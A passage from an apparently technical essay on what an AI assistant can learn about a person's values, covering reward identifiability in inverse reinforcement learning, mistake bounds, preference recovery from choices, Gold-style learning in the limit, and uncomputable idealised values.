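Observing her in a second environment can determine her reward up to an added constant. By the formula above, any two rewards that fit her behaviour in the first environment differ by *w*(*s*) − γ Σ *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *w*(*s′*) for some function *w*. If both also fit her behaviour in the second environment, their difference must have the same form with that environment's transition probabilities and discount factor, and possibly another function in place of *w*. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if the two expressions can be equal only when at least one of the two functions is constant. Any two rewards that fit both environments then differ only by a constant, which has no effect on behaviour. If no reward fits both, at least one of the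 assumptions about the person is false.

For the person with the invitation, the outage is a very informative second environment. If she replies at once while the calendar is down, the hobby reward becomes hard to defend. But the environments have to differ in a relevant way. A new colour scheme for the calendar would leave the transition probabilities unchanged, so the assistant would learn nothing about her reward. If the relevant difference is very small, the equations for *v* can be solved but are badly conditioned, so small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

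A deadline can sometimes substitute for a second environment. If the task ends at a known time with a known final reward, the person's behaviour changes as the end approaches, because future rewards matter less and less. Cao and colleagues, extending a 2021 result by Kim and others, show that this change can determine a reward that stays the same throughout, again up to a constant. The person must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, and her possible courses of action must differ enough in how much time she would spend in each state.

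A learner may not need to identify the reward fully. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that a learned reward can transfer to new environments without being fully identified, if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, a 2022 paper by Joar Skalse and others, provides a general framework for such results, in which each source of data rules out some transformations of the reward and each use of the reward is unaffected by some.

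### Tasks that the learner chooses

A learner that can design the environments can make fast progress. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits the reward in each task into the person's part, θ*, which is the same in every task, and the task's part, *R*, which the learner knows. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, *R* rewards successful parallel parking and θ* covers courtesy to other drivers, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars. The person always acts optimally for θ* + *R*.

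Because *R* comes in known units, doubling θ* would change how she trades it off against *R*. Two versions of θ*, say θ and θ′, are therefore equivalent in all tasks only if they differ by a constant. This is because in a task with *R* = −θ′, a person with θ′ is indifferent between all policies. If θ − θ′ isn't constant, a person with θ gets more from one state than from another, and she strictly prefers the better one in an environment that lets her choose between them. The learner removes the remaining constant by fixing the reward of one reference state at 0.

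The learner can then find θ* by binary search. It designs a task in which the person, in every state except the reference state, can either stay there forever or move to the reference state, and it adds a bonus *R*(*s*) to each state *s*. The person stays if θ*(*s*) + *R*(*s*) is positive and leaves if it is negative. Suppose the person assigns a value of −0.3 to the state in which the assistant archives newsletters unread, and the assistant knows only that this value lies between −1 and 1.

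| Bonus | True total (hidden from the assistant) | Her choice | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | leaves | −1 to 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | stays | −0.5 to 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.05 | leaves | −0.5 to −0.25 |
| 0.375 | 0.075 | stays | −0.375 to −0.25 |

Each task halves the range. After seven tasks, the midpoint is within 0.01 of the truth, and after ten it is within 0.001. Reaching accuracy ε takes a number of tasks proportional to log(1/ε). The number of states doesn't affect how many tasks are needed, because a single demonstration covers all of them, each with its own bonus.

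After seven tasks, the assistant also has a guarantee that none of its estimates of the states' values is off by more than 0.01, provided that she never errs and θ* stays fixed. The first task alone, with every bonus at 0, shows which states she minds more than the reference state, which is all the objection set *B* would record. The later tasks only measure how much she minds.

### Tasks that the world imposes

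An assistant can rarely choose a person's tasks so as to run a binary search on her preferences. In the other half of their paper, Amin and colleagues let the tasks arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy is worse than the person's own by more than ε, the learner has made a mistake, and the person demonstrates what she would have done. Otherwise she does nothing. She has to notice these mistakes but doesn't have to say how large they are.

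The learner can no longer identify θ* in general. If the same task came up every day, it could copy her first demonstration and never make another mistake, but it would learn nothing more about θ* after the first day. It can still limit its total number of mistakes, using a method borrowed from linear programming.

Let *d* be the number of unknown values in θ*, one for each state except the reference state. Each policy has a vector *x* that lists the discounted share of time it spends in each of these states, so the policy is worth (θ* + *R*) · *x*. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in *d* dimensions, that is certain to contain θ*. In each task it acts as if the centre *c* of the ellipsoid were the truth. Suppose it chooses a policy with vector *x*, this turns out to be a mistake, and the person demonstrates a policy with vector *x**. Then:

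- (θ* + *R*) · (*x** − *x*) > ε, because her policy is better by more than ε.
- (*c* + *R*) · (*x** − *x*) ≤ 0, because the learner's policy was the best one for *c*.

Subtracting gives (θ* − *c*) · (*x** − *x*) > ε, so θ* lies on a known side of a flat cut through the centre *c*. The learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the half that remains. This ellipsoid extends past the cut, so it has more than half the old volume, but at most e^(−1/(2(*d* + 1))) times the old volume. With ten unknown values, each mistake reduces the volume by at least 4.4%.

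The shrinking can't go on forever. Any point that a cut removes differs from θ* by more than ε/2 in at least one coordinate, so a small region around the truth always survives. Comparing the volume at the start with the volume of this region gives a limit of

2*d*(*d* + 1) ln(4√*d*/ε)

mistakes, which grows like *d*² log(*d*/ε). For ten unknown values and ε = 0.1, the limit is 1,064. No learner can do dramatically better in the worst case. An adversary can keep setting *R* so that, given everything the learner has found out, a state's total is equally likely to be positive or negative. Any learner then errs about half the time, and Amin and colleagues show that it makes at least on the order of *d* log(1/ε) mistakes.

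These numbers apply when the person demonstrates a complete policy. If she shows only a single course of events each time, the learner has to pool a batch of mistakes before each cut, and the limit on its mistakes holds only with high probability and grows roughly with 1/ε² as well. She also has to start her demonstration in the state where the learner went wrong, because if she started from the beginning, she might never reach that state and her demonstration would be irrelevant to the mistake.

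### When the last mistake is over

The ellipsoid learner changes its conjecture only after a mistake, so the bound on its mistakes also bounds its mind changes. As with other such bounds, the learner can be certain that its conjecture is final only after making the maximum number of mistakes, here 1,064. If the assistant has made 300 mistakes, followed by five years without one, the bound still allows 764 more. The total may never reach 1,064, because the proof doesn't show that the bound is tight. Perhaps the assistant handled only email in those five years, and a new kind of task, such as planning a funeral, would lead to more mistakes.

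Amin and colleagues prove a partial converse, that if no possible task could cause another mistake, the centre of the ellipsoid is within ε of θ* in every coordinate. But the learner can't bring this about while someone else chooses the tasks.

The ellipsoid is a better guide than the number of mistakes so far. The two inequalities above also imply that the learner's loss in any task is at most twice the largest gap between θ* and *c* in any coordinate. So if no point of the ellipsoid is more than ε/2 from the centre in any coordinate, the assistant can be certain that it will make no more mistakes, even if it has made only 300. Whether the ellipsoid becomes this small depends on what the tasks have tested. If no task has made the person weigh her family's wishes against cost, the ellipsoid will still be long in that direction, however many years have passed.

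In some environments, a person's behaviour cannot reveal all of her values. Amin and colleagues consider a learner that can choose the task reward but not the environment. If every policy in that environment spends the same share of time in some state, her behaviour cannot reveal how she values that state. If the time policies spend in different states varies in every direction, the learner can identify her reward function θ*, and greater variation makes its estimate more accurate.

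### What choices between pairs determine

Economists have studied a similar question about choices. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) imagine an experimenter who offers a person one pair of options after another and looks for a ranking that fits all the person's answers. Total indifference always fits, just as the zero reward does, so the experimenter has to exclude it, but excluding it alone isn't enough.

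Suppose each option is a share of her evening, from 0 to 1, that the assistant keeps free of messages, and she always prefers a larger share. Their counterexample uses a series of false conjectures, in which the *k*th has her utility falling from 1 at share 0 to 0 at share 1/*k*, then rising back to 1 at share 1. If no question involves a share of exactly 0, any finite set of her answers fits a conjecture whose 1/*k* is smaller than every share she has been asked about. An assistant that adopts these conjectures one after another agrees with every answer she gives, but it converges on a ranking in which a completely interrupted evening ties for best with a completely free one.

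*Preference Identification* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, contains a more drastic case. Whatever the person's preferences, an experimenter can fit every finite set of her answers perfectly and still converge on the conclusion that she is indifferent among all the options. Yet if her preferences are continuous, the complete infinite record of her answers would determine them. In Gold's negative result, too, the full stream of objections determines the set, but a learner that only ever has a finite part of the stream may not identify it.

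As with Gold, the remedy is to restrict the class. Chambers and colleagues require every candidate ranking to be *locally strict*, which means that for any two options, one at least as good as the other, there is a nearby pair with a strict preference. This excludes broad regions of indifference. They also require the class to be *closed*, so that a sequence of candidates can't converge to something outside it, as the false conjectures about the evening did. The questions must come arbitrarily close to every option and eventually compare every pair of options that the experiment uses. Under these conditions, the learner's ranking gets closer and closer to hers as the answers accumulate, however the learner chooses among the rankings that fit the answers so far.

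Assuming that more is better is often enough to produce such a class. For preferences of this kind, the 2018 version also proves that either at some point no ranking in the class fits her answers, which means an assumption was false, or the set of rankings that still fit shrinks towards a single one. So an assistant can, in principle, measure how far apart the remaining rankings are and know that its own is no further than that from the true one.

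If the person sometimes picks the option she likes less, there may be no ranking that fits all her answers. The learner can adopt the ranking that contradicts the fewest of them. Chambers and colleagues prove that the probability of a large error in this ranking goes to zero as she answers more questions, if the pairs are random and cover all the options, ties almost never occur, and she picks the better option more than half the time. The learner doesn't have to know how often she errs or on which questions. Assuming that she is usually right is much weaker than assuming an exact formula for her errors, such as the exponential rule many reward learners use.

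A ranking doesn't show how strongly she prefers one thing to another. If she ranks a quiet evening above a call from her mother, and the call above a work meeting, the values 10, 5 and 0 fit her choices as well as 10, 9 and 0 do. This is why Chambers and colleagues find utilities harder to learn than preferences. Any ranking that fits her choices will converge, but the utility function has to be chosen with care. *Recovering utility* (2023) addresses this harder problem. If she maximises expected utility, her choices between lotteries show how strong her preferences are. Set the meeting at 0 and the quiet evening at 1. If she prefers a guaranteed call from her mother to a 60% chance of the quiet evening (and otherwise the meeting), but not to a 70% chance, the call is worth between 0.6 and 0.7 to her. Further questions can narrow this range, just as the bonuses did for the newsletters.

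### Conjectures that never stop moving

Gold's learners choose from a list, but rewards and utilities are real numbers, which can't be listed. However many tasks or lotteries the assistant has used, infinitely many values still fit, so it can't expect to reach exactly the right one and stay there. Success therefore has to mean that the error goes to zero, or that the conjecture eventually stays within ε of the truth.

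A binary search that reports the midpoint of its range revises its conjecture after every task even while converging as fast as the method allows, so frequent revisions in the log don't mean it is failing to converge. If the log showed no revisions for a year, the likely explanation would be that the search had received no new information.

Rounding the conjecture doesn't always stop the revisions. If the true value is −0.35, the midpoints keep falling on both sides of it, and a learner that rounds to one decimal place will switch between −0.3 and −0.4 forever. In a binary search, a learner that keeps its conjecture until the evidence shows that it is off by more than ε makes finitely many mind changes and ends within ε of the truth. Its conjecture eventually stops changing, as Gold required, but may not be exact.

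### When the ambiguity remains

More data can't always remove the ambiguity, and some recent work shows that the ambiguity is worse for realistic models of people. Most research on IRL assumes exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward's weight by a fixed factor γ for each step of delay. Experiments suggest that people are closer to *hyperbolic* discounting, where a reward *t* steps away has weight 1/(1 + *kt*) for some positive *k*. Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefits have a reward of 30. With *k* = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so a person buys the membership. Once she has it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

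A hyperbolic discounter might stick to her original plan, buy the gym membership and not use it, or foresee this and not buy it. Skalse and Abate define a noisy version of each type and ask what unlimited observation would determine. In nearly all environments that end after a bounded number of steps, it would not determine what she would do if she discounted differently. In these environments, each reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour in her but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting with factor γ, unless γ equals the weight she gives to the next step relative to the present one. An assistant could still predict whether she will go to the gym, but it couldn't work out from her behaviour in that environment what would be best for her with consistent discounting.

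Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask instead how much loss the remaining ambiguity can cause. They call the set of rewards that fit the evidence the *feasible set*. Most existing methods, they point out, treat an arbitrary member of this set as the true reward without estimating what happens if it's wrong. They propose choosing the action or policy whose worst-case loss over the feasible set is smallest, and they call that loss the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for the purpose at hand.

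Suppose that only the chore reward and the hobby reward remain feasible. While the calendar works, the evidence has an uninformativeness of 0, because checking first is optimal under both. During the outage, the losses are:

| Action | Loss if the chore reward is true | Loss if the hobby reward is true | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply at once | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Try the calendar | 5 | 0 | 5 |

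If the assistant has to pick one action, it should reply at once. If it may randomise, it can reduce the worst expected loss to about 2.2 by trying the calendar with probability 4/9. The same evidence is therefore complete for one purpose and quite poor for another. An assistant that computes this loss before acting can learn that it should ask her first, even if its policy hasn't changed in years.

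*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) follows a similar order for the case where people compare outcomes on several objectives at once. It first works out which rewards would produce the same comparisons, then what a learner can guarantee without knowing which of those rewards is the true one.

Under the worst-case approach, the assistant's best conjecture can be a reward function it already knows to be false. The choice that is as close as possible to the true reward in the worst case is a kind of centre of the feasible set, and Lazzati and Metelli note that this centre needn't belong to the set. With only the chore and hobby rewards left, the centre is the reward halfway between them.

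## Values that no program computes

For almost every target so far, there is a program that, given any act, halts and correctly outputs whether the person objects. Someone who doubts that human values are like this could mean any of three things. Perhaps each person's values are computable, but people could differ in so many ways that no single program can learn every possible person's values. Perhaps a person's values are the verdicts she would reach after enough reflection, and nobody can calculate in advance how much is enough. Or perhaps even a procedure that may revise each answer any finite number of times cannot determine her values.

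### A person who defies every prediction

Let the person label the acts in numerical order, and let the assistant predict each label before she gives it. This assistant predicts whichever label has been more common so far, and "fine" if there is a tie. It can be wrong every time:

| Act | Assistant's prediction | Her label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | fine (tie) | objectionable |
| 1 | objectionable | fine |
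| 2 | fine (tie) | objectionable |
| 3 | objectionable | fine |

She objects to the even-numbered acts, a pattern that a better assistant would soon pick up. But some other person would defeat the better assistant, because the recipe works against any assistant that is a program. It runs the assistant on the labels so far, then gives the label the assistant doesn't predict. The resulting objection set is computable, since anyone can find the label for act 500 by running the assistant through acts 0 to 500. Its program is the assistant's code plus a line or two to reverse each prediction, so the values that defeat an assistant needn't be much more complicated than the assistant.

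This is a *diagonal argument*, and Putnam used one in 1963 against Carnap's rules of confirmation. As Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam required such a rule to be computable and to learn any computable pattern in the data, meaning that the probability it gives to the pattern's next instance eventually rises above 0.5 and stays there. No rule meets both demands, because a program can generate data that defeat any computable rule by picking, at each step, an outcome to which the rule gives a probability of at most 0.5.

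Carnap answered that he would consider only laws of "finite span", in which each outcome depends on a fixed number of the outcomes just before it. Putnam's example of a law outside this class was that the prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously. The designer of an assistant could likewise assume that nobody objects to exactly the prime-numbered acts. This assumption about people may well be true, and the diagonal argument shows that the designer must make some assumption of this kind.

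Putnam preferred a method that waits for people to propose hypotheses and adopts the earliest proposal that fits all the data. This method converges to any true computable hypothesis that someone proposes. Sterkenburg replies that this is an outline for a method, and that Carnap's approach allows an equally open-ended outline. Once we specify where the proposals come from, we have a particular method again, and if it is computable, it fails on some computable pattern.

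### Gold's version

Gold's learners have to conjecture programs, not make predictions. A conjectured program may never halt on the next act, so we can't always find out what it implies and do the opposite. Gold's result that no computable learner identifies every computable set therefore needs a different kind of proof, which makes the learner change its mind forever. *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem* (Schubert, 1974) takes this result as its starting point.

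At any stage, the person has labelled finitely many acts. She might object to every later act or to none. Either way, the set of acts she objects to is computable, so a learner that identifies every computable set must converge correctly on it. The two sets differ, so the learner's final conjectures must differ, and at least one of them must differ from its current conjecture. A program can therefore try longer and longer runs of all "objectionable" or all "fine" labels until one makes the learner change its conjecture. The person gives those labels, and the program starts searching again from there.

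A program generated her complete set of labels, so the set is computable, yet the learner never settles. This is consistent with the success of identification by enumeration, which needs a list of sets and a program that decides membership in all of them. No such list contains every computable set. If one did, a person could object to act *n* exactly when the *n*th set on the list doesn't contain *n*. The set of acts she objected to would be computable but would differ from every set on the list.

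### Learners that are not programs

One option is to drop the requirement that the learner be computable. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes a predictor that takes a weighted average of all computable hypotheses and shifts the weight towards those that predict well. If the loss on each prediction is −log₂ of the probability given to the person's actual label, the predictor's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis with initial weight *w* by at most log₂(1/*w*). For an initial weight of 1/1,024, the excess is at most 10 bits over the person's whole life, whatever labels she gives.

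AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, applies the same idea to values. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how AIXI treats every computable reward function as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones more initial weight, and updates the weights as it observes more. AIXI is not computable either, so we can define an ideal learner for computable values but can't run it.

Some versions of the weighted average, due to Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin, make predictions that are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of approximations that converges to each prediction. As Sterkenburg points out, anyone who wants to use a prediction must at some point stop and take the current approximation. If a program decides when to stop, the whole method is a program, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could make that decision, the method isn't really available to us.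 Giving the learner a halting oracle doesn't help, because the diagonal argument also works for learners with that oracle, and again at every level above that.

Acting adds a further difficulty. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that AIXI is not even limit-computable, but that a version of it is if the agent may accept a policy whose value is within some ε of the best. The tolerance helps when two plans are equally good. The approximations to their values may overtake each other forever, so an agent that always picks the plan currently ahead may never settle. An agent that switches only when the other plan looks better by a fixed margin eventually stops switching. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that for some values there is no best policy. A person might want a letter sent, but as late as possible. Whatever day the assistant chooses, the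 next day would have been better, and never sending it would be worst of all.

The person who defies predictions raises a separate problem if the assistant tries to predict her, because each then simulates the other and the simulations may never end. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of strategies in which mutual modelling works. It uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it, and that can answer at random when a definite answer would make itself false. Against someone who always does the opposite of what the assistant expects, the consistent prediction is a probability of one half. The class contains all computable strategies and the best responses to beliefs about the class, and the construction is limit-computable.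 This removes the logical obstacle to two agents reasoning about each other, but Sterkenburg's question about when to stop waiting still applies.

### What she would say after enough reflection

So far in this section, the person's values have been computable but hard to learn. They may not be computable if we identify them with her considered judgement. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that people's intuitive values may differ from those they reach by deliberate thought. Let *v*(*n*, *s*) be her verdict on act *n* after *s* days of thinking about it. If *v* is computable and she changes her verdict on each act only finitely many times, then "she would object to act *n* on reflection" is a trial-and-error predicate. Putnam's Theorem 1 implies that some trial-and-error predicates are not computable.

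Her attitude is quite reasonable in the following example. Act *n* is promising to live by code *n*, where each code is a finite list of rules written in first-order logic. She objects to promising to live by a code that contains a contradiction. She reflects on a code by deriving its consequences one at a time, and she doesn't object until she finds a contradiction. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every such list, whether it contains a contradiction.

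A learner that can conjecture only programs that always halt can therefore never hold a correct conjecture about her. Each such program is wrong about infinitely many codes, because a program wrong about only finitely many could be made correct by adding a finite table of corrections. The phrase "the codes that contradict themselves" still describes her objection set exactly, so an assistant could have the right description of her values and be unable to tell whether it applies to code 12.

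The assistant can still converge on each question separately. It copies her reflection, and for each code there is a day after which its verdict is always correct. The same is true of any finite list of codes, since the assistant only has to wait until the last verdict on the list settles. But there is no day by which its verdicts on all the codes are correct. If the verdicts after 1,000 days of reflection were correct for every code, then a program that imitated her reflection for 1,000 days and stopped would decide which codes contradict themselves, which no program can do. So on day 1,000, as on every other day, infinitely many of the assistant's verdicts are still wrong, even if every verdict that anyone will ever ask for is already right.

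The assistant's verdict on a single act can therefore become final, and so can its verdicts on everything in this year's diary, but its picture of her values never stabilises as a whole. As with the halting set, the assistant also can't compute how long to wait before treating its verdict on a given act as final. Wyeth and colleagues draw the corresponding distinction for numerical values, between functions that a program can approximate to a precision chosen beforehand and functions that it can approximate only to "arbitrary but unknown precision".

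### Limits of limits

Some values are beyond any procedure that revises each answer finitely often. Let act *n* be signing up for automated service *n*, and suppose that the person objects to a service if there is even one request that it will never answer. A program can check whether a service has answered requests 0 to *a* within *b* steps. Let *G*(*n*, *a*, *b*) be "no objection" if it has and "objection" if it hasn't. Her true verdict is then

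lim *a*→∞ lim *b*→∞ *G*(*n*, *a*, *b*).

Evaluating this means holding *a* fixed while *b* grows until the verdict settles, then repeating the process for larger and larger *a*. If a service answers everything except request 1,000, the verdict for *a* = 999 settles on "no objection", which is wrong. From *a* = 1,000 onwards, it settles on "objection". Schubert calls such a function *2-limiting recursive*, extends the definition to any number *k* of nested limits, and notes that each additional limit makes more functions reachable.

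The two limits cannot be collapsed into one by letting *a* and *b* grow together, however this is done. Let *f* be any program that outputs a verdict on each service at every step. Since programs can refer to their own code, there is a service that handles request *r* by running *f* on its own code from step *r* onwards and answering as soon as *f* outputs "objection".

- If *f* settles on "no objection" for this service, then requests with high enough numbers never get an answer, so she objects.
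- If *f* settles on "objection", every request eventually gets an answer, so she doesn't object.

Either way *f* settles on the wrong verdict, unless it never settles at all.

Schubert pictures a double limit as an ever-growing community of thinkers. In the example, thinker *a* checks only requests 0 to *a*. Each thinker eventually settles, and all but finitely many settle on the right verdict. But we have no method for identifying those thinkers, even in the limit. Voting doesn't help, because a program that combines their current verdicts into one is a single trial-and-error process, which the argument about *f* rules out.

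Such a community can also learn any computable set from labelled data, which no single computable learner can do. Thinker *i* guesses the shortest program it has found that fits the first *i* labels and hasn't yet produced a wrong answer elsewhere. Eventually, all but finitely many thinkers guess a correct program.

Limits on evidence can also prevent a learner from answering a question, whatever its computing power. One example is whether a person objects to only finitely many acts. Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, describe a "demon" that defeats every method for a question of this form. In the running example, the person plays the demon. She labels the next act "fine" whenever the assistant's current answer is "infinitely many", and "objectionable" otherwise. If the assistant settles on "infinitely many", it is wrong,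 because her objections stop. If it doesn't, she makes infinitely many objections, and it never settles on the correct answer.

An assumption about the person can make a similar question easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which, with finitely many exceptions, either all swans are white or all swans are black. No finite number of sightings can refute either hypothesis. But a learner that changes its guess whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far are the other colour will eventually settle on the right answer. An assistant could use the same method for a person who is known to object either to almost everything or to almost nothing.

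### Testing a conjecture without deriving its predictions

A program can sometimes test a conjecture even if no program can work out what the conjecture implies about each act. The usual way to test a theory is to derive a prediction, wait for the observation and compare the two, but Kelly and Schulte prove that the first step is not always necessary. They construct a hypothesis that uniquely predicts every observation, and a program that eventually rejects the hypothesis if it is false and never rejects it if it is true. The predictions are so far from computable that no program could produce them even with any finite number of nested limits.

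The codes of conduct allow a simpler version, in which the person answers with a number instead of "fine" or "objectionable". She says 0 if the code is free of contradictions, and otherwise gives the number of symbols in the shortest derivation of a contradiction. The hypothesis under test is that all her answers are correct. No program can predict her answers, because it could then decide which codes contradict themselves, and no program can do that. But a program can check them. If she says 212, it goes through the finitely many derivations of up to 212 symbols. If she says 0, it searches for a contradiction for as long as it runs. The program eventually finds any wrong answer, and it never rejects the hypothesis because of a correct one. Kelly and Schulte's hypothesis uses the same technique, pairing each prediction with a number that helps the program check it.

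The trick depends on the person having infinitely many possible answers. Kelly and Schulte prove that if there are only finitely many possible observations at each step, any complete hypothesis that a program can refute in this way has computable predictions. The same is true under a weaker standard, which requires the program to settle on "true" exactly when the hypothesis is true. So if the person says only "fine" or "objectionable", and we assume nothing else about her labels, no program can test even by the weaker standard whether she objects to exactly the codes that contradict themselves. An assistant therefore has reason to ask her to explain her labels when it tests conjectures of this kind.

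The test can also be slow to detect errors. If she says 0 for a code whose shortest contradiction has a billion symbols, her answer is false from the start, but the program may not detect this for years. Kelly and Schulte show that some delay is unavoidable, because a program that always rejected the hypothesis as soon as the data contradicted it could be used to compute the predictions. In their own example, the program may even need later observations to detect that earlier ones were inconsistent with the hypothesis. Passing every test so far therefore doesn't show that the evidence already collected is consistent with the conjecture.

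This counts against Bayesian methods that arithmetic can define. Bayesian updating gives a contradicted hypothesis a probability of zero at once, so it can't make use of the delay. For Kelly and Schulte's hypothesis, no such method succeeds on every stream of data, although an ordinary program does. Each Bayesian method does succeed on a set of streams to which its own prior gives probability 1, and Kelly and Schulte leave it to the reader whether that is good enough. They also ask whether any hypothesis of real scientific interest behaves like theirs, which they built for the purpose. A person's values may not behave this way, but the result removes one objection to the idea that they do, because values can be testable even if no program can derive them.

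### Menus too large to search

Economists describe a person's choices with a *choice function*, which takes a menu of options and returns the ones she would choose. In two 1985 papers, *On effectively computable realizations of choice functions* and *The minimum degree of recursively representable choice functions*, Alain Lewis studied whether a program could compute such a function. He had already worked on both subjects in two Stanford reports.

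*Recursive Rational Choice* (Lewis, 1981) distinguishes representing a choice function from realising it. The options are bundles of goods in computable quantities, and a menu is any set of bundles whose membership a program can decide. The person ranks the bundles and chooses the best on each menu. For each menu, some program recognises the bundles she would choose, so her choices have a computable representation. But unless her choices are trivial, no single program maps every menu to her choices. A later report, *Relatively Recursive Rational Choice* (Lewis, 1981), shows that realising the function takes at least a halting oracle for machines that already have a halting oracle. Trial-and-error predicates need only the ordinary halting oracle, so no single limit is enough for these choices.

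A person's choices can be uncomputable even when her preferences are simple. Suppose that menu *n* always offers an evening at home, and also offers a concert on day *t* if program *n* halts after exactly *t* steps. The person prefers any concert to staying at home. A program can check whether a given concert is on the menu, but predicting whether she stays at home requires knowing whether program *n* ever halts, which no program can decide for every *n*. The obstacle here is an infinite menu that she knows only through a program, and even an assistant that knew her ranking perfectly could not always predict her choice. With a finite list of options and a program that compares any two of them, the assistant can find the best by going through the list. Lewis leaves finite sets of alternatives aside, mentioning that Campbell had treated them in 1978.

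### Are anyone's values really uncomputable?

The case against uncomputable human values is that people are finite. A person gives finitely many verdicts on finitely many acts in her lifetime, and every finite set is computable because a program can store it as a table. Unlimited time for reflection doesn't change this if her memory stays limited. If her brain has *m* bits of memory and works deterministically without new input, it must repeat a state within 2ᵐ steps and then loop. A program could simulate it for that long and check whether a verdict had settled. So her values can be uncomputable only if we idealise her as having infinitely many questions to answer and unlimited memory.

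Being part of nature doesn't by itself make her verdicts computable. Sterkenburg finds it hard to evaluate the claim that nature produces only computable sequences, and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature is not, as far as he knows, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are." If the claim is true and also holds for the idealised person, a program could in principle compute the verdict she would hold on any act after any number of days, and her settled verdicts would be at worst a trial-and-error predicate.

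However, the computability of her verdicts is of little practical help, because nobody has the table that lists them. The guaranteed waiting time is also too long to be useful. With only 300 bits of memory, 2ᵐ is already larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An assistant whose user is finite may therefore be in much the same position as one whose user's values are uncomputable, since neither can wait until the verdicts are certain to be final.

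The case that some values are uncomputable comes from people who think an AI system should follow idealised values rather than actual ones. Whether idealised values are computable depends largely on how we define them. What a person would say after a year of reflection with a given library is computable if she is, because the year ends. What she would say after "enough" reflection has no cut-off and may be computable only in the limit. A more ambitious definition might use a series of ever better informed versions of her, each reflecting until it settles, and count as her values the verdict that all but finitely many of them reach. That verdict is a double limit, which perhaps no single process of reflection would reach.

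A designer has some reason to avoid the more ambitious definition. *On the Computability of AIXI* proposes that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit-computable, because this is the highest level that an ordinary machine can approximate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same proposal, and describes the limit-computable functions as those with an *anytime algorithm*, which we can interrupt at any time for its current best answer. The same standard seems sensible for idealised values, since a target that no machine can approximate is of little use. It would still allow definitions that include "after enough reflection", so the assistant would still face Sterkenburg's difficulty of having to act on an interim verdict with no way to tell how good it is.

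All of these definitions also assume that a settled verdict exists. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from more basic values and reasons, and that treating those values as always commensurable assumes the preferences are complete. If they are incomplete, a person who reflects on whether to move closer to her mother or keep her job may go back and forth forever. Finding out whether she ever settles can be harder than finding out what she settles on. For example, an idealised person's verdict on act *n* might flip each time service *n* answers the next request in order. Her verdict then settles if and only if some request never gets an answer, and no trial-and-error process can decide that for every service.

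## Values missing from the learner's hypothesis class

Gold's definition of success covers every set in the hypothesis class and no others. If a person's objections form a set outside the class, a learner can satisfy the definition no matter what errors it makes about those objections.

Suppose an assistant's hypothesis class contains the set of multiples of each positive integer, and it conjectures the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the objectionable acts its user has mentioned. The user objects only to acts 6, 12 and 20. Once she has mentioned all three, the assistant conjectures the even numbers and never changes this conjecture. Its log would be the same if she objected to every even-numbered act but had mentioned only these three.

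Another assistant's hypothesis class contains only finite sets of acts, and it always conjectures the set of acts its user has objected to so far. If she objects to every even-numbered act, the assistant adds an act each time she voices a new objection and never finishes. All its conjectures are false, although each one classifies more acts correctly than the one before.

If a learner works through a list of sets that doesn't include the target, labelled data eventually rule out every set it tries. A finite list runs out, which proves that the class is wrong, while an infinite list keeps the learner revising forever. This requires error-free labels, but most reward learners assume that people sometimes pick the worse option, so a single choice can make a hypothesis less probable but can't refute it.

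### The least wrong hypothesis

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it according to how well the hypothesis predicted each observation. The updated probabilities are called the *posterior*. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, asked where the posterior goes if none of the hypotheses is true. He proved that, under certain conditions, it ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, which may have more than one member. As *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) explains, these are the hypotheses closest to the truth in *relative entropy*, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true probability of observation *x* is *p*(*x*) and a hypothesis gives it probability *q*(*x*), the relative entropy is

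Σ *p*(*x*) ln(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over all possible observations. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a similar result for models too rich to describe with finitely many numbers.

For example, a person's mother calls in the evenings, and the assistant has two hypotheses, that the person takes 90% of these calls or that she takes 20%. In fact she takes 60%, each independently of the others. Every call she takes raises the log-odds of the first hypothesis against the second by ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.504, and every call she declines lowers them by ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.079. The expected change per call is therefore

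0.6 × 1.504 − 0.4 × 2.079 ≈ 0.07.

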